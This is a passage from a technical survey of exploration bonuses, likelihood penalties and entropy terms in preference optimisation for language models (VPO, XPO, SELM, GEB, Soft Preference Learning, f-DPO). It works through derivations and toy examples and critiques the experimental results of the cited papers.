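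The experiment also differs from the algorithm in the theorem. Both answers in each pair came from the current policy, which is the sampling rule that can fail. β was 0.1, and α was 0.00001 in the first round, half that in the second and zero in the third. If the code weights the two terms as the formula does, the penalty's initial gradient with respect to an answer's log-probability is about 5,000 times smaller than that of the DPO loss. A term that small seems unlikely to explain a two-point gain, although its relative influence grows as the policy learns to rank the pairs.

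### Self-Exploring Language Models

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) derive almost the same loss in *Self-Exploring Language Models*. They add the highest reward any answer could get to the reward-fitting objective, subtract the average reward of the reference policy's answers to fix the offset, and add the usual KL penalty. The result, called SELM, is the online VPO loss with π_cal = π_ref.

Their argument that the term explores well rests on its gradient. An average over the reference policy's answers can be rewritten as a weighted average over the trained policy's own answers:

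E_ref[∇log π(y|x)] = E_π[exp(−r̂(x, y)/β) ∇log π(y|x)],

where r̂ = β log(π/π_ref) is the implicit reward. The penalty therefore pushes hardest against the policy's own answers with low implicit rewards, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that it steers the policy towards rewarding areas. But an answer's implicit reward is low precisely when training has already made the answer less likely. The term amplifies what the policy has learned and adds no information about answers that nobody has compared.

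They also prove that the term lowers the likelihood of answers from the policy that minimises the implicit reward under a KL penalty. The exact solution for this policy is proportional to π exp(−r̂/β), and since exp(−r̂/β) equals π_ref/π, it is the reference policy. The theorem is therefore another way of stating that the penalty lowers the likelihood of the reference policy's answers.

In practice, SELM splits a preference dataset into three parts. In each iteration, the latest model writes one new answer per prompt, and a small ranking model called PairRM compares it with the two answers already in the dataset. The best and worst of the three become the training pair, and the penalty applies to the new answer. If the new answer ranks first, DPO pushes its likelihood up while the penalty pushes it down. The trained model then becomes the reference policy for the next iteration. Zhang and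 colleagues use the proof technique of Xie and colleagues to prove a guarantee, but it covers a version of the algorithm closer to XPO.

They trained Zephyr-7B-SFT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. On Zephyr, α = 0.0001 gave nearly the same results as iterative DPO, and a large α made the model too optimistic to benefit much. XPO's largest α was 0.00001, a tenth of the value that made little difference on Zephyr. The implementations differ, but the comparison adds to the doubt about whether the penalty caused XPO's gains.

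In "Self-Exploring Language Models" (SELM), larger values of α shifted the model's answers towards higher PairRM scores, but PairRM also supplied the training labels, so this measures improvement on the proxy reward. SELM's samples also had higher implicit rewards than those of iterative DPO. If each model scores its own samples, the average implicit reward is β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. In that case, the higher rewards show that SELM moved further from the reference policy, which it would do whether or not it had found better answers.

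More surprisingly, after the first iteration SELM gave both the preferred and the rejected answers in held-out data a higher likelihood than DPO did. These answers came from other models, so a penalty on the policy's own samples may have shifted some probability back towards them.

### Gains over iterative DPO

Cen and colleagues also ran VPO on Zephyr-7B-SFT, with hyperparameters and baseline results from the SELM paper. All three methods therefore have length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. The table takes the best iteration of each run:

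| Method | Starting model | Iterative DPO | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPO | Zephyr-7B-SFT | 22.2% | 22.5% |
| SELM | Zephyr-7B-SFT | 22.2% | 24.3% |
| SELM | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 33.9% | 34.7% |
| XPO | Llama-3-8B, supervised | 27.3% | 29.4% |

VPO's result is effectively a tie. Cen and colleagues tried two ways of ranking the new answers and report the better checkpoint. By the third iteration, VPO had fallen to 22.15%, against 22.19% for DPO. In the second iteration, its two win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, 21.84% and 18.78%, are identical to SELM's, which would be a strange coincidence for separately trained models.

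The SELM comparison is the strongest of the four because Zhang and colleagues tuned the hyperparameters for iterative DPO. On Zephyr, SELM was level with DPO after one iteration, slightly behind after two and two points ahead after three. In direct comparisons, it also beat a DPO model trained on twice as much data. On the ten-point MT-Bench, its best averages over three runs were ahead by less than 0.1 for both starting models. On six academic benchmarks, its final averages were ahead by 0.5 points for Zephyr and 0.2 for Llama.

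The penalty probably helps a little in these settings, since every comparison favours it, although two of them share a baseline. Researchers dispute whether such a term makes a KL-regularised policy explore at all. These results don show whether exploration explains the gain, because none of the benchmarks measures how often a policy found a good answer that the reference policy would hardly ever give. Ordinary chat requests are also a poor test for the failure in the two-answer example, because they have many good answers and a supervised model already gives some of them fairly often.

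### Counts and measured uncertainty

Later methods reintroduce an explicit measure of the uncertainty that remains given the data. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) bases its optimism on a confidence set of rewards that the comparisons have not ruled out. In special cases, this is equivalent to count-based exploration, a standard technique in reinforcement learning. A typical count bonus is proportional to 1/√N for an option tried N times, so unlike the penalty in VPO, XPO and SELM, it shrinks as annotators judge the same option more often.

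Counting works poorly for text because a language model seldom writes the same long answer twice, so nearly every count would be zero or one. Reinforcement learning researchers face the same problem in large environments. They fit a density model, which estimates how familiar a situation is, and convert its output into a pseudo-count. A paraphrase of a common answer can then be treated as familiar even if it has never appeared before.

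*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) adds exploration bonuses to constrained alignment, where the policy should earn a high reward while keeping a second score, such as harmfulness, within a limit. Answers outside the data may be better or more harmful than expected, so the online algorithm, O-PD-DPO, has one bonus for the reward and another for the constraint. Under the Bradley-Terry model, its guarantee bounds both the shortfall in reward and the violation of the limit.

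The word "exploratory" can also describe a method that collects no new answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) addresses models that describe images and sometimes mention things that are not there. Its method, UE-DPO, trains on fixed preference pairs and changes the weight of individual tokens. It first finds the word the model would predict from a blurred copy of the image, when the model relies mainly on habits of language. If the model still scores that word above the correct one when shown the clear image, UE-DPO treats the correct word as uncertain.

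Suppose the preferred description of a photograph mentions ships, and the score for "ships" barely changes when the image is blurred. If the word is also uncertain, UE-DPO raises its weight in the DPO gradient from 1 to as much as 1 + α. In rejected descriptions, it lowers the weight of uncertain words that do depend on the image, to no less than 1 − α, to avoid penalising correct details in an otherwise bad answer. UE-DPO uses uncertainty only to direct learning within the existing data, so it cannot find good answers that the dataset lacks, as the online methods aim to do.

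## When a KL constraint cancels an exploration bonus

VPO and SELM both begin by adding a reward's value as a bonus when fitting the reward. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, by Li, Oh and Li, argues that this bonus has no effect on the policy under a KL penalty. The argument is correct for the simplest form of the bonus, but it depends on the reward's arbitrary offset, which VPO and SELM fix.

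### Why the bonus cancels

In its simplest form, optimistic fitting chooses the reward that minimises

L(r) − κ J*(r),

where L(r) is the Bradley-Terry loss and J*(r) the reward's value, as in VPO, and κ is the weight on the bonus.

Take any policy π. The rewards for which π is the best policy all have the form

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + c(x),

where c(x) can be any number. They all fit the comparisons equally well, because c(x) cancels from the gap between two answers. The value for one prompt is β log Z(x), and inserting this reward gives

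β log Σ π_ref(y|x) · (π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) · e^(c(x)/β) = c(x).

The value therefore equals the offset for every policy π. Any policy can have any value, and the bonus gives no reason to prefer one policy to another.

Of the two reward models that fit the toy record equally well, the one that scores c at 0 has a value of 0.73 at β = 1 without centring, and the one that scores c at 5 has a value of 2.82. The bonus seems to favour the second, although adding 2.10 to every score in the first raises its value to 2.82 too, without changing its policy.

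The proof by Li, Oh and Li is shorter. They replace r with β log(π/π_ref), which sets c(x) to zero. The bonus then vanishes and the ordinary DPO loss remains.

If the offset is free, adding a larger constant to every score always lowers the objective, so it has no minimum. The result is therefore best taken to mean that the bonus can't choose between policies. Training with the bonus could still do harm. The derivative of J*(r) with respect to one answer's score is the probability that the best policy for r gives that answer. If each answer has its own score and all scores start equal in the toy problem, gradient training raises the scores of a and b at a rate of 0.45κ each and the score of c at only 0.10κ. A reward model trained this way would drift towards familiar answers, so the bonus would discourage exploration.

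### Fixing the offset

In VPO, Cen, Mei and colleagues set the average reward under π_cal to zero. This determines c(x), and the value becomes

J*(r) = β KL(π_cal‖π) − β KL(π_cal‖π_ref).

The first term depends on the policy and the second is a constant, so online VPO rewards distance from π_cal and the bonus no longer cancels. When π_cal = π_ref, no shift can make the values of the two toy rewards equal.

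The average reward that SELM subtracts has the same effect, since a constant added to every score drops out of the bonus.

Capping the reward would also fix the offset, but with a milder effect. Suppose no score in the toy problem may exceed 5. The scores 1, 0.5 and 0 can then all rise by 4, which gives a value of 4.73, while the scores 1, 0.5 and 5 stay at 2.82 because c is already at the cap. If the gap between a and b remains 0.5, the highest possible value is 4.81, with a and c both at the cap. With the bonus, the unseen answer c then has the same score as the best known answer a, and the probability of c rises from 10% to 12%. With π_cal = π_ref and no cap, increasing the score of c can raise the value without limit.

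The cancellation thus requires that nothing else in the training fixes the offset.

### The explanation for earlier gains

Li, Oh and Li accept that SELM, XPO and VPO can work in practice, and attribute this to "adaptations and approximations" that depart from the simple bonus. In SELM, the value of the unshifted reward vanishes, and only the subtracted average remains, as a likelihood penalty on reference answers. VPO assumes a calibration distribution with an average reward of zero, but in its place uses rejected answers, whose average reward need not be zero. XPO relies on the logarithm in the KL penalty to connect the policy's log-ratio with the reward.

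The criticism of VPO's rejected answers is fair. The criticism of SELM is weaker because its objective includes the subtraction, so the cancellation result no longer applies.

To test the theory, Li, Oh and Li trained a baseline called the Failed Exploratory Bonus (FEB), which omits these adaptations. Under a KL penalty, FEB's loss is the DPO loss, and its reported scores are identical to DPO's. The KL results for FEB therefore provide no experimental evidence about SELM, XPO or VPO.

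### Other divergences

The paper extends its argument to other penalties on drift. Write w for π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). An f-divergence is an average E_ref[f(w)] for some convex function f with f(1) = 0. The reverse KL used in RLHF has f(w) = w log w, and the forward KL has f(w) = −log w. After the same kind of substitution, the bonus becomes

β E_ref[w f′(w) − f(w)].

With a reverse KL constraint, the exploration bonus reduces to a constant. With a forward KL constraint, it becomes β E_ref[log w] plus a constant, where w is the ratio of the policy's likelihood to the reference policy's. This term rewards the policy for assigning high likelihood to samples from the reference policy, and it is highest when the two policies are equal. Li, Oh and Li find that the bonus also favours the reference policy under the Hellinger distance, which lies between the two KLs in the α-divergence family, and conclude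 that the bonus makes training more conservative.

That conclusion also depends on the offset. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, give the exact solution for a broad class of these penalties. In the notation used here, it is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · (f′)⁻¹((r(x, y) − λ(x))/β),

where λ(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Adding a constant to every reward raises λ(x) by the same amount and leaves the policy unchanged, just as with the KL penalty.

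Li, Oh and Li leave out λ(x) and divide by a normalising factor afterwards. This gives the same result as including λ(x) for the reverse KL, but not in general. With the forward KL and β = 1, for example, their formula multiplies the reference probabilities of two answers with rewards of −1 and −2 by 1 and 1/2 before normalising. If both rewards fall by 1, the preferences stay the same, but the factors become 1/2 and 1/3, which changes the odds between the answers.

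With the exact solution and a free offset λ(x), the value can again be any number for any policy, so the bonus cancels for all these divergences. The bonus pulls the policy towards the reference only if the designer sets λ(x) to zero.

Centring the reward on reference samples has the opposite effect. The reference policy then scores zero on the regularised objective, so the optimal value cannot be negative, and it is positive whenever another policy is best. An optimistic bonus therefore pushes the policy away from the reference. For the forward KL, the centred bonus is β E_ref[log w + 1/w − 1]. For a toy policy that gives a and b 10% each and c 80%, this bonus is 1.92 at β = 1, while E_ref[log w] is −1.15. The reference policy scores zero on both. So SELM's adaptation can extend beyond the KL penalty, although the bonus no longer simplifies to an ordinary likelihood term.

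### The optimism condition and one bonus

Li, Oh and Li propose a condition that any exploration bonus should meet. Extra probability on an answer must earn more bonus if a sampling distribution π_s seldom gives that answer:

∂²L_bonus / (∂π(y|x) ∂π_s(y|x)) < 0.

They use the reference policy as π_s, but an intermediate checkpoint could take its place.

To meet the condition, their General Exploratory Bonus (GEB) changes the reward inside the value so that it depends explicitly on π_ref. After simplification, the bonus is β E_ref[u f′(u) − f(u)], where the designer chooses u as a function of π. In the simplest cases, u falls as π rises. For the reverse KL, the choice u = 2 − π gives, apart from constants,

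L_bonus = −E_ref[π(y|x)].

Training therefore adds κ E_ref[π(y|x)] to the DPO loss, which penalises the probability of reference samples instead of their log-probability. In the toy problem, each unit of probability adds 0.45κ to the loss if it is on a or b, and 0.10κ if it is on c. The term therefore moves probability towards c from the first step, whereas a penalty on log-probability has no average effect at that step.

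On its own, the new bonus is highest when the policy always gives the answer that is least likely under the reference policy. In a language model, that answer is probably meaningless text, so the preference loss and a small κ have to keep the policy from producing it.

The formula is also awkward for long answers. A 200-token answer with an average token probability of 0.5 has a total probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰, and the gradient of π shrinks in proportion. If the bonus used whole-answer probabilities, it would have no measurable effect at the weights Li, Oh and Li tried, so the implementation presumably rescales the bonus, for example by averaging over tokens.

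Two other choices are u = 1/π and, for the reverse KL, u = arctanh(1 − π) + 1. The first gives a bonus of E_ref[1/π], which grows without limit as an answer becomes less likely. The second turns out to be familiar, because

arctanh(1 − π) = ½ log((2 − π)/π),

which for small π is close to −½ log π plus a constant. It is therefore almost the same likelihood penalty as in XPO and SELM, at half the weight. Li, Oh and Li themselves show that suitable choices of u reproduce the penalties in XPO, SELM and VPO. By their own condition, then, the penalties in XPO and SELM were already optimistic.

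### Rare answers and uncertain answers

Optimism is supposed to favour answers whose quality is uncertain. GEB uses rarity under the reference policy as a rough substitute for that uncertainty. Like the penalty in VPO, its bonus does not depend on how often annotators have judged an answer. In the toy problem, GEB would still favour c over a after a thousand comparisons had settled the quality of c.

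The substitute makes the most sense early in training. If every judged answer so far came from the reference policy, the answers that policy rarely gives are also the ones with the fewest judgements. As online data accumulate, an answer's rarity under the reference policy and its number of judgements can diverge. Updating the reference policy after each round, which the algorithm allows, reduces this mismatch, but the algorithm still doesn't count how often annotators have judged an answer.

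The optimistic formula of Hahami and colleagues can be derived by treating e^(r/β) as the probability that an answer with reward r succeeds, after shifting rewards so that the highest possible is zero. Averaging over the uncertain reward gives the answer's overall chance of success. With the reference policy as the prior, Bayes' rule then gives a policy proportional to π_ref(y|x) E[e^(r/β)]. The bonus comes entirely from the spread of reward estimates, so two answers with the same distribution of estimates get the same bonus even if one is a million times rarer under the reference policy. Answers with different spreads can get different bonuses, so a KL penalty doesn't cancel them.

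Wu and colleagues measure uncertainty relative to the comparisons collected so far. Given two answers, they look for two candidate reward functions that disagree strongly about the difference in reward between the answers but disagree little about previous pairs. If annotators have already compared the same two answers n times, the uncertainty is at most 1/√n. To calculate the bonus, they multiply the uncertainty by a confidence factor, cap the result at 1 and average it over comparison answers from the current policy.

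They prove that this method's total shortfall over T rounds grows only like log T under a broad class of f-divergences, assuming a finite set of candidate rewards that includes the true one. Computing the uncertainty requires a new optimisation in every round, which may take a lot of compute. To avoid this, they propose a second algorithm that uses the sensitivity of the best policy to small changes in the reward. GEB needs much less compute than the first method because it reuses probabilities that training already computes.

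### Applying the bonus to rejected answers

In practice, Li, Oh and Li apply the GEB term only to rejected answers. A penalty on every sampled answer would also lower the probability of preferred answers, adding to the likelihood displacement that DPO can already cause.

They argue that the restriction preserves optimism because rejected answers have low probability. But the term lowers the probability of the answers it covers, so if rejected answers were the rare ones, it would push the policy away from rare answers. The algorithm as written also samples both answers in a pair from the same policy, so there is no general reason for the rejected one to be rarer.

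Penalising rejected answers more strongly may improve the policy without any exploration, as with VPO's use of rejected answers. An ablation on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 gives some support to this explanation. It covers the three choices of u under three divergences, and the restricted bonus had a higher win rate than a bonus on all answers in all nine cases. On average, the restricted bonus beat DPO by 1.8 points, while the bonus on all answers, which is closer to the theory, beat it by only 0.6.

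### Comparison with DPO, SELM, XPO and VPO

The main experiments started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and from a supervised version of Llama-3-8B. Each run had three iterations on UltraFeedback prompts, with a reward model called URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B choosing the preferred answers. For evaluation, Li, Oh and Li sampled 64 answers to each held-out prompt and measured the win rate against the starting model. These are the results with a reverse KL penalty:

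| Method | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 78.42% | 73.11% |
| SELM | 77.56% | 74.19% |
| XPO | 79.71% | 72.40% |
| VPO | 78.57% | 71.61% |
| GEB, u = 2 − π | 81.00% | 74.34% |
| GEB, u = 1/π | 80.00% | 74.76% |
| GEB, u = arctanh(1 − π) + 1 | 79.71% | 74.98% |

The best GEB variant beats DPO by 2.6 points on Mistral and 1.9 on Llama, but the best variant differs between the two models. Li, Oh and Li also report results for the best of several values of κ, a setting DPO doesn't have, and this probably inflates the gains somewhat. They name no separate judge for these win rates. If URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, which labelled the training pairs, also scored the answers, part of the improvement may reflect its biases.

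They repeated the comparison with DPO five times for each of the 18 combinations of two models, three divergences and three GEB variants. All 18 average differences favoured GEB, by 0.9 to 3.1 points, with standard deviations typically around one point. The p-value was below 0.05 in 13 cases. A strict correction for 18 tests would require a p-value of about 0.003, and only the smallest one comes close. GEB still probably improves slightly on DPO, because all the differences are in the same direction. The repeated runs did not include SELM, XPO or VPO. In the table, GEB leads the best earlier method by 1.3 points on Mistral and 0.8 on Llama, which is too little for single runs to establish that GEB is better.

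On Mistral, the choice of divergence affected the win rate much more than the bonus did. DPO's win rate fell from 78.42% with the reverse KL to 72.69% with the Hellinger distance and 51.11% with the forward KL. FEB lowered the last two figures further, to 71.54% and 47.53%, as one would expect from a term that pulls the policy back towards the reference. On Llama, FEB lowered the win rate under the Hellinger distance but raised it slightly under the forward KL.

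GPT-4 judged the Llama models' responses on a separate test, AlpacaEval 2.0. With the reverse KL, DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 25.72%, and the three GEB variants had 28.27%, 26.10% and 24.90%, in the order of the table. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, all three variants improved on DPO's 67.6% by between 0.8 and 3.4 points, and the variant with the lowest AlpacaEval score improved the most.

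### Evidence of exploration

Policies trained with GEB under the reverse KL gave more answers that were improbable under the reference policy. Like SELM's higher implicit rewards, this shows only that the policies moved further from the reference.

The GEB variants produced hardly more varied text than DPO. Distinct-2, the share of two-token sequences in the sampled answers that are distinct, was 0.2700 for DPO and between 0.2694 and 0.2738 for the GEB variants. GPT-4 rated the answers for coherence from 0 (fully coherent) to 3 (nonsense). With the reverse KL, DPO averaged 1.24 and the GEB variants between 1.08 and 1.32, so the bonus did not make the policy produce nonsense at the weights used.

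The results changed little while the bonus term was between one hundredth and one millionth the size of the main loss. Larger bonuses hurt performance, and smaller ones returned it to DPO's level. An effect from a term one millionth the size of the main loss is surprising, but this ratio compares loss values, and the gradients that change the policy may have a different ratio.

The most direct test of exploration used a toy problem with 1,000 possible answers, each with its own parameter. Li, Oh and Li made the best answer very unlikely at the start, so a bonus for rare answers was certain to favour it. Over 5,000 iterations with 32 comparisons each, DPO settled on a worse answer, while all three GEB variants found the best one. Whether such a bonus helps a language model depends on how many of its rare answers are good. There seem to be no independent replications yet, and no published replies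 from the developers of SELM, XPO or VPO.

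## Entropy and diversity terms

Preference training usually makes a model's answers more alike. Entropy and diversity terms are meant to keep the model producing several different good answers, rather than to find better ones as an exploration bonus is. This variety matters to someone who asks for ten story ideas, and to anyone who can check many attempts at a hard problem and needs only one to be right.

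### How preference training narrows answers

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, rewrite the exact solution in terms of annotators' choices. If a share p of annotators prefers y to the only alternative, and the reward fits their choices exactly, then

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) p^(1/β).

If the reference policy gives both answers equally often, then at β = 0.1 an 80:20 split among annotators becomes about a million to one in the fine-tuned policy. Even a 55:45 split becomes 88:12.

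The small β explains this narrowing better than the KL penalty, to which Slocum and colleagues attribute it. At β = 1 the 80:20 split stays 80:20, and with no penalty the best policy gives only the top-scoring answer. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues point out in *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) that if several answers tie for the top score, any one of them can take all the probability.

*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that under a KL penalty, equally rewarded answers keep the relative probabilities they had at the start of training, so the penalty preserves variety among them but doesn't add any. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports a similar pattern in path-planning tasks, outside preference training. Diversity kept falling without a KL penalty. Adding the penalty preserved some diversity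 but lowered training accuracy.

### Wording, meaning and correctness

Distinct-2 and longer versions such as distinct-4 measure variety of wording, as does self-BLEU, which scores how much each answer overlaps with the others and falls as variety rises. Two answers can mean the same thing without sharing a phrase, so researchers measure variety of meaning by comparing embeddings (vectors that lie close together for similar texts) or by training a classifier to decide whether two answers are equivalent.

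These measures can disagree. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on a learned reward. The average number of answers with distinct meanings fell from 5.28 to 2.08, while distinct-4 fell only from 93.9% to 92.8%. With a 70-billion-parameter model, distinct-4 rose but the number of meanings fell. GEB's distinct-2 scores, which hardly differed from DPO's, are therefore weak evidence of how varied its answers are in meaning.

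When a program can check answers, researchers often report pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. Variety raises pass@k if it helps the policy solve more problems, but the metric does not count different correct solutions, so a policy that repeats one correct proof for each problem scores 100%.

Entropy can also refer to different quantities. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) distinguishes the average entropy per token, the entropy of whole responses, and the entropy of the final answers extracted from them. A policy that always gives the same wrong answer but phrases it in many ways would have high response entropy and zero final-answer entropy. None of the three measures whether the likely responses are correct.

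Variety within a prompt is how much repeated answers to one prompt differ, and variety across prompts is how much answers to different prompts differ. A model that writes a different story for each title, but always the same story for a given title, has plenty of variety across prompts and none within them. Baldo and colleagues saw "galactic" appear in nearly every story, which is a loss of variety across prompts. Shi and colleagues also measured variety across prompts, but most of the experiments below compare many sampled answers to the same prompt.

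### The entropy bonus

An entropy bonus adds λH(π) to the objective. Since H(π) = −E_π[log π(y|x)], the bonus is a likelihood penalty computed on the policy's own samples.

Sampling answers and lowering their log-probabilities would not implement it, however. Frequent answers would receive more of these pushes, but the pushes cancel on average, because E_π[∇log π(y|x)] = 0. The true gradient also accounts for the change in which answers the policy gives:

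∇H(π) = −E_π[log π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x)].

The gradient of the policy's entropy is the same as the policy gradient for a reward of −log π(y|x). The designer can therefore add a bonus of −λ log π(y|x) to the reward for each sampled answer. This bonus is 4.6λ for an answer with a probability of 1% and 0.69λ for one with a probability of 50%.

With a KL penalty as well, the objective becomes

E_π[r(x, y) + β log π_ref(y|x) − (β + λ) log π(y|x)].

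Dividing by β + λ turns this into a constant minus the KL divergence of π from

π_opt(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(β/(β+λ)) exp(r(x, y)/(β+λ)),

so π_opt is the best policy. The bonus weakens the reward, as a larger β would. It also raises the reference probabilities to a power below one, which a larger β would not do. In the toy problem with the true rewards:

| | a | b | c | Entropy | Average true reward |
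|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5, λ = 0 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| β = 1, λ = 0 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| β = 0.5, λ = 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.73 |

The last two rows divide the reward by the same amount and differ only in the influence of the reference policy. The bonus doubles the probability of c, the worst answer, because c was rare.

An entropy bonus can also help. If two answers are equally good but the reference policy gives one of them nine times as often, a KL penalty alone keeps the ratio at 9:1 for every β, while adding an entropy bonus with λ = β reduces it to 3:1.

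An entropy bonus is risky for a language model because there are so many possible bad answers. Suppose 1,000 sensible answers share 99.9% of the reference probability equally, a trillion nonsense strings share the other 0.1% equally, and the sensible answers score one point higher. (A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows more than a trillion strings of three tokens.) With β = 0.1 and no bonus, the best policy produces nonsense about once in 22 million answers. With λ = 0.1, it produces nonsense 87% of the time. With λ = 0.01, the rate is about one in 700,000, so a small bonus may be harmless even when a larger one makes most answers nonsense.

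### Entropy without a reference policy

With β = 0, the reference policy drops out of the objective, and the solution is π ∝ exp(r/λ). Only the reward model then prevents the policy from producing nonsense. In the toy problem with c scored at 2, an entropy bonus with λ = 1 gives c 63% of the probability, compared with 27% under a KL penalty with β = 1.

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested this replacement by training Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used RLOO, a reinforcement-learning method without a critic, and added −(λ/|y|) log π(y|x) to each answer's reward in place of the KL penalty. Dividing by the answer's length, |y|, stops the policy from increasing the bonus by writing more. They tried six values of λ, from 0.01 to 0.5.

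At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, where training with a KL penalty worked well, the entropy runs quickly over-optimised whatever the value of λ. At 10⁻⁷, the smallest model trained stably and beat its supervised starting point, but it did about as well with λ = 0. The largest model was also stable at that rate, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised in every entropy run, even at 5 × 10⁻⁸, and never beat its starting point.

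Entropy fell during the stable runs and rose during the over-optimised ones. Çağatan and Akgün attribute the failure to the lack of a restoring force. As the policy drifts, a KL penalty grows and pulls it back towards the reference policy, while the entropy bonus gives a larger reward to any answer that has become improbable. The 2.8-billion-parameter model kept drifting even when they restricted the size of each update by cutting PPO's clipping range from 0.2 to 0.0001.

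They then reversed the sign, so that training penalised entropy. At 10⁻⁶ the smallest model now trained stably with λ = 0.05 or 0.1, which suggests that the entropy bonus had contributed to its collapse. The 2.8-billion-parameter model still did not improve at any setting they tried, so the missing reference policy was probably a separate problem.

Each setting had one run on one task, and the middle-sized model oddly did worst. The experiments also replaced the KL penalty with an entropy term instead of using both. They are good evidence that an entropy term cannot replace the KL penalty, but weak evidence about a policy trained with both.

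The same objective has an offline form. Rearranging its solution as in DPO gives r = λ log π + λ log Z, and the resulting loss on a pair is

−log σ( λ log π(y_w|x) − λ log π(y_l|x) ).

Adding length normalisation and a required margin between the two answers turns this into the SimPO loss. SimPO performs well offline, and Çağatan and Akgün suggest that the fixed data and the margin partly replace the reference policy. But this protection is limited, because in their tests on Pythia-1B, SimPO over-optimised with every margin at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. It did much better at 2 × 10⁻⁷.

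### Separate weights for entropy and closeness

Soft Preference Learning (SPL), the method of Slocum and colleagues, keeps the reference policy and sets the two weights independently. Its DPO-style loss is

−log σ( (β+λ) log(π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)) − β log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ).

The optimal policy is the ordinary KL solution raised to the power β/(β+λ) and renormalised. Slocum and colleagues call (β+λ)/β a global temperature because it flattens the distribution over whole answers, whereas the usual sampling temperature flattens each token's distribution separately. The results can be very different. Suppose half of a policy's answers are one fixed sentence, and the other half share a different first word and then split evenly among 100 continuations. A token temperature of 2 changes nothing, because every token choice is already even, but a global temperature of 2 cuts the fixed sentence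 from 50% to 9% of answers.

If β + λ = 1 and the reference policy is neutral, the policy's answers split in the same proportions as the annotators' preferences. Slocum and colleagues got their best results between this setting and ordinary DPO. Noise in the annotations may be one reason. Annotators of the Anthropic dialogues used in the study disagree 37% of the time, and if much of that disagreement is random error, favouring the majority improves the answers.

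They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on those dialogues with β = 0.1 and global temperatures from 1 to 11, then sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They measured variety by embedding distance, logical disagreement and difference in content, with GPT-4o-mini rating the last two, and compared each with three measures of quality. SPL offered a better trade-off than DPO with a raised token temperature on all nine combinations, and beat every sampling method they tried on six of them. At the highest temperatures, the ratings for difference in content fell again because GPT-4o-mini often rated poor answers as less diverse.

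At a global temperature of 11, the exact solution would produce mostly nonsense, yet SPL's answers stayed largely coherent. This is probably because the loss uses only the answers in the preference pairs, so training has little direct effect on the nonsense strings and stops well short of the exact solution. Reinforcement learning would lack this protection because the policy receives the bonus for whatever it generates.

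Slocum and colleagues also sampled 128 solutions to each of 200 problems from GSM8K and 200 from MATH. They trained the models on preferences and checked final answers only for evaluation. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. With 128 attempts per problem, SPL solved 10% more of the hard GSM8K problems than DPO and 4% more than DPO with a raised token temperature. These subsets are small, so the sizes of the gains are uncertain.

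Flattening a policy can lower its success rate on one attempt but raise it over many, because a policy that solves a problem with probability p succeeds at least once in N independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose flattening changes p from 0.9 to 0.5 on an easy problem and from 0.001 to 0.01 on a hard one. The average success rate across the two problems falls from 45% to 26% with one attempt, but rises from 56% to 86% with 128 attempts.

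Other work uses the same two weights for different purposes. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) extends the objective to multi-step programming tasks, to stop the policy from settling on a few solutions. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) presents H-DPO, which adjusts the weights in the opposite direction to make the policy more concentrated on its most likely answers than ordinary DPO does.

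*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) maximises entropy while requiring an average reward at least as high as the RLHF policy's and a KL no higher. The solution has the same form as the one above, and the paper claims its entropy is at least as high as the RLHF policy's. But if the RLHF policy exactly maximises reward minus β times KL, no other policy can meet both limits, because it would score at least as well on that objective, which has a unique maximiser. Entropy can therefore increase only if a limit is loosened or if training left the RLHF policy short of the optimum.

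### Reverse KL, forward KL and the divergences between

Changing the divergence is another way to keep more answers in use. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, generalise DPO by replacing the logarithm of the ratio w = π/π_ref with f′(w), the derivative of the function that defines the divergence. Their method, f-DPO, minimises

−log σ( β f′(w_w) − β f′(w_l) ),

where w_w and w_l are the ratios for the preferred and rejected answers. For the reverse KL, f′(w) is log w plus a constant, which gives ordinary DPO. For the forward KL it is −1/w. The α-divergences, with f′(w) = (1 − w^(−α))/α, run from the reverse KL at α = 0 to the forward KL at α = 1. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, with f′(w) = log(2w/(1 + w)), also lies between the two in its effects. The derivation, like that of χPO, does not work for a pure χ² penalty.

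(Names vary: *Probe with Participation Trophies* calls KL(π‖π_ref) the forward KL, whereas Wang and colleagues call it the reverse KL.)

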